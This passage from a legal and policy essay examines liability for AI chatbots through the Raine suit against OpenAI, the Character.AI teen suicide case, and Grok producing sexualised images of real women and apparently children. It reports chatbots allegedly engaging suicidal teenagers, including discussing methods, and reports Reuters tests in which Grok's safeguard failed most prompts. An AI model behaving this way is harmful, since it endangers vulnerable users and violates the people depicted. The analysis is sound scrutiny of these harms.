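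OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. In its court filing, quoted by Futurism, the company also blames any harm on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", partly on the ground that he had broken the terms of service by using ChatGPT while underage.

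The misuse defence is weak. Using ChatGPT in this way may have broken OpenAI's rules, but the company plainly expected conversations about suicide, because it had written instructions for them. It could also expect teenagers to ignore an age rule that it did little to enforce. The causation defence is much stronger. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died without ChatGPT, and his earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to that question. They also made him one of the people crisis safeguards are meant to protect.

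California law helps the parents in one respect. In most states, the injured person has to prove that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Since *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a plaintiff in California only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps because OpenAI has far better data on ChatGPT's benefits than any family could obtain.

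Present evidence does not justify condemning ChatGPT under the net-harm standard. The foreseeable-misuse standard would justify condemning the version Adam used if his parents prove their main allegations, because OpenAI could have made the model refuse to discuss suicide methods while giving up very little. His parents first asked for something close to this. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they wanted ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone discussed methods, along with age checks and parental controls. In the amended complaint, they go further and seek "hard stops" in conversations about suicide generally, which is harder to defend.

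Human review would cost more. If 0.15% of 900 million users needed a five-minute review each week, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but false alarms would expose many private conversations to strangers. Reviewing only the most worrying conversations would be cheaper and less intrusive.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and says they notify parents about safety concerns. The Raines object that the controls are optional and easy to bypass. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact whom the company can notify. A later case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, after these changes. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end a conversation in which Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

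The case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven others in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) compares many of the states' claims to those that Meta had recently settled.

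### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became intensely attached to one of these characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked. She alleged that the company deliberately attracted children and designed characters to pass as real people. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the claims.

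In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement in principle covered several families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). No jury decided whether the design was defective. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

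No net figure exists here either, although the benefits are mostly entertainment and companionship. A utilitarian might say that enough enjoyment outweighs a few deaths. Scanlon would reject that trade for the same reason he would stop the football broadcast to free Jones. The foreseeable-misuse standard leads to a similar result if Garcia's allegations are true, since the company knew children used its service.

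An effective safeguard was available. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats and would check users' ages. Adults kept the service. It is less clear whether the change was cheap for the company. It blamed its bankruptcy on legal, regulatory and operational problems, and an outsider cannot tell how much losing teenage users contributed. Some of those teenagers may also have moved to chatbots with fewer protections.

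### Grok and sexual images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to use Grok to edit any picture on the site. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly, often where the women and their friends would see them.

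The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The campaign group could not tell how many of its images were edited photographs of real people, so neither total is a count of victims. But even if only a small fraction were, a very large number of people would be affected.

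xAI had ample warning. In August 2025 it launched a video tool with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at *The Verge* got a topless video of Taylor Swift from a prompt that did not mention nudity. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups then asked American regulators to investigate. Separate "nudification" apps had been doing the same thing for years, so xAI could have predicted the misuse before it launched anything.

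Musk blamed the users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but did nothing to protect the women whom subscribers targeted. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

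That safeguard worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kinds of request.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its questions, whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's new features, concerned foreseeable misuse.

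The editing feature, as xAI released it, fails both standards. Undressing strangers has no benefit worth counting, and people who wanted to edit holiday photographs did not need it. A risk-utility comparison weighs the harm against the burden of adding the missing safeguard, not against all of Grok's benefits. Nudification apps already existed, but they did not publish their pictures in replies beneath the victim's own post, so Grok added a good deal of harm. Refusing to sexualise photographs of identifiable people would have been a small burden. The main drawback is that the tool would sometimes refuse a harmless request, such as one for a swimwear advertisement, and xAI's competitors had already accepted that.

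### The European ban on nudification

The EU's new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person made without that person's consent, and sexual images of children. It is illegal to sell an app to make such images, or to provide a system for any other purpose without reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban also applies to anyone who deploys a system to make the images. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

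For companies that sell these systems, the ban therefore depends on the system's purpose or its safeguards. A dedicated nudification app is banned because of its purpose, and it would also fail the net-harm standard because it has few other uses. A general image generator is banned only if its safeguards are inadequate. This requirement puts the foreseeable-misuse standard into public law, and a provider cannot meet it by pointing to millions of satisfied users.

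The ban does not depend on effect alone. If it did, one successful trick by a determined user could make a careful provider's system illegal. But regulators will look at effects when they judge whether the provider's measures were reasonable. A filter that failed in 45 of 55 simple tests would be hard to defend. A model also cannot detect whether the person in a photograph consented. The simplest solution is to refuse all such requests involving real people, which inconveniences consenting adults very little.

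Open-weight models are harder to judge because the provider might argue that its safeguards were reasonable when it published the model, even if users later removed them. That argument is much weaker if anyone can disable the safeguards by changing a line of code, and stronger if the provider also kept sexual images out of the training data.

American federal law mainly deals with the images once they exist. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not require makers of image generators to include safeguards.

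### Whether AI is a product

European law now treats software as a product. This is still disputed in the United States, where OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims but can still pursue negligence, which is harder to prove.

Older rulings support both sides. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous mushroom and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. In 2020 another appeals court held that an algorithm that advised judges on bail was not a product under New Jersey law. In lawsuits over social media in 2023, a California state judge rejected product liability claims but allowed negligence claims. A federal judge in the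 same state examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product liability claims continue.

Judge Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia*. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction works well for age checks or a missing button for reporting a character, but less well for refusals, because a rule that stops a chatbot from discussing methods is a design feature that affects only what the chatbot writes. Her decision came before any trial and does not bind the court in San Francisco.

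Congress could settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability. By contrast, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, as long as the developers publish information about how the systems work and where they fail.

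The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, favours product liability. In its 2023 comments on a European proposal, it argued for strict liability for general-purpose systems, because victims can rarely see enough of a system's workings to prove that its developer was careless. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has since proposed the heaviest liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, with protection for weaker or narrower ones. His proposal would reward developers for building safer systems without requiring a regulator to choose the design. However, it depends on companies being able to pay damages, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that some may not be.

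Opponents argue that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises Judge Conway for giving the First Amendment only cursory attention before saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech. She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots write, according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The speech argument has force against a rule that would stop adults from discussing suicide with a chatbot at all, since many books and films deal with the subject. It has much less force against age checks or notifications to parents, which do not depend on what opinion is expressed.

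The legal scholar Eric Goldman is more worried about innovation. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers in such lawsuits could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The danger is greatest for small companies, which may settle even weak claims because they cannot afford a trial. But a company can reduce its legal risk by adopting the safeguards its competitors already use.

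Companies also argue that users are responsible for their own actions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In California, a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person has a duty to protect that person, under a line of cases that began with *Tarasoff* in 1976. Chatbots are not therapists, but McBain points out that it is often unclear whether a chatbot is offering treatment, advice or companionship.

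The argument is strongest when an adult hides a plan from a chatbot that gives only ordinary information. It is weaker when the user states the plan, because the developer can design the system to respond to it. It is weakest when the user is a child in crisis. Children are less able to make an informed choice, and a company that can tell which users are children can protect them without limiting what it offers adults.
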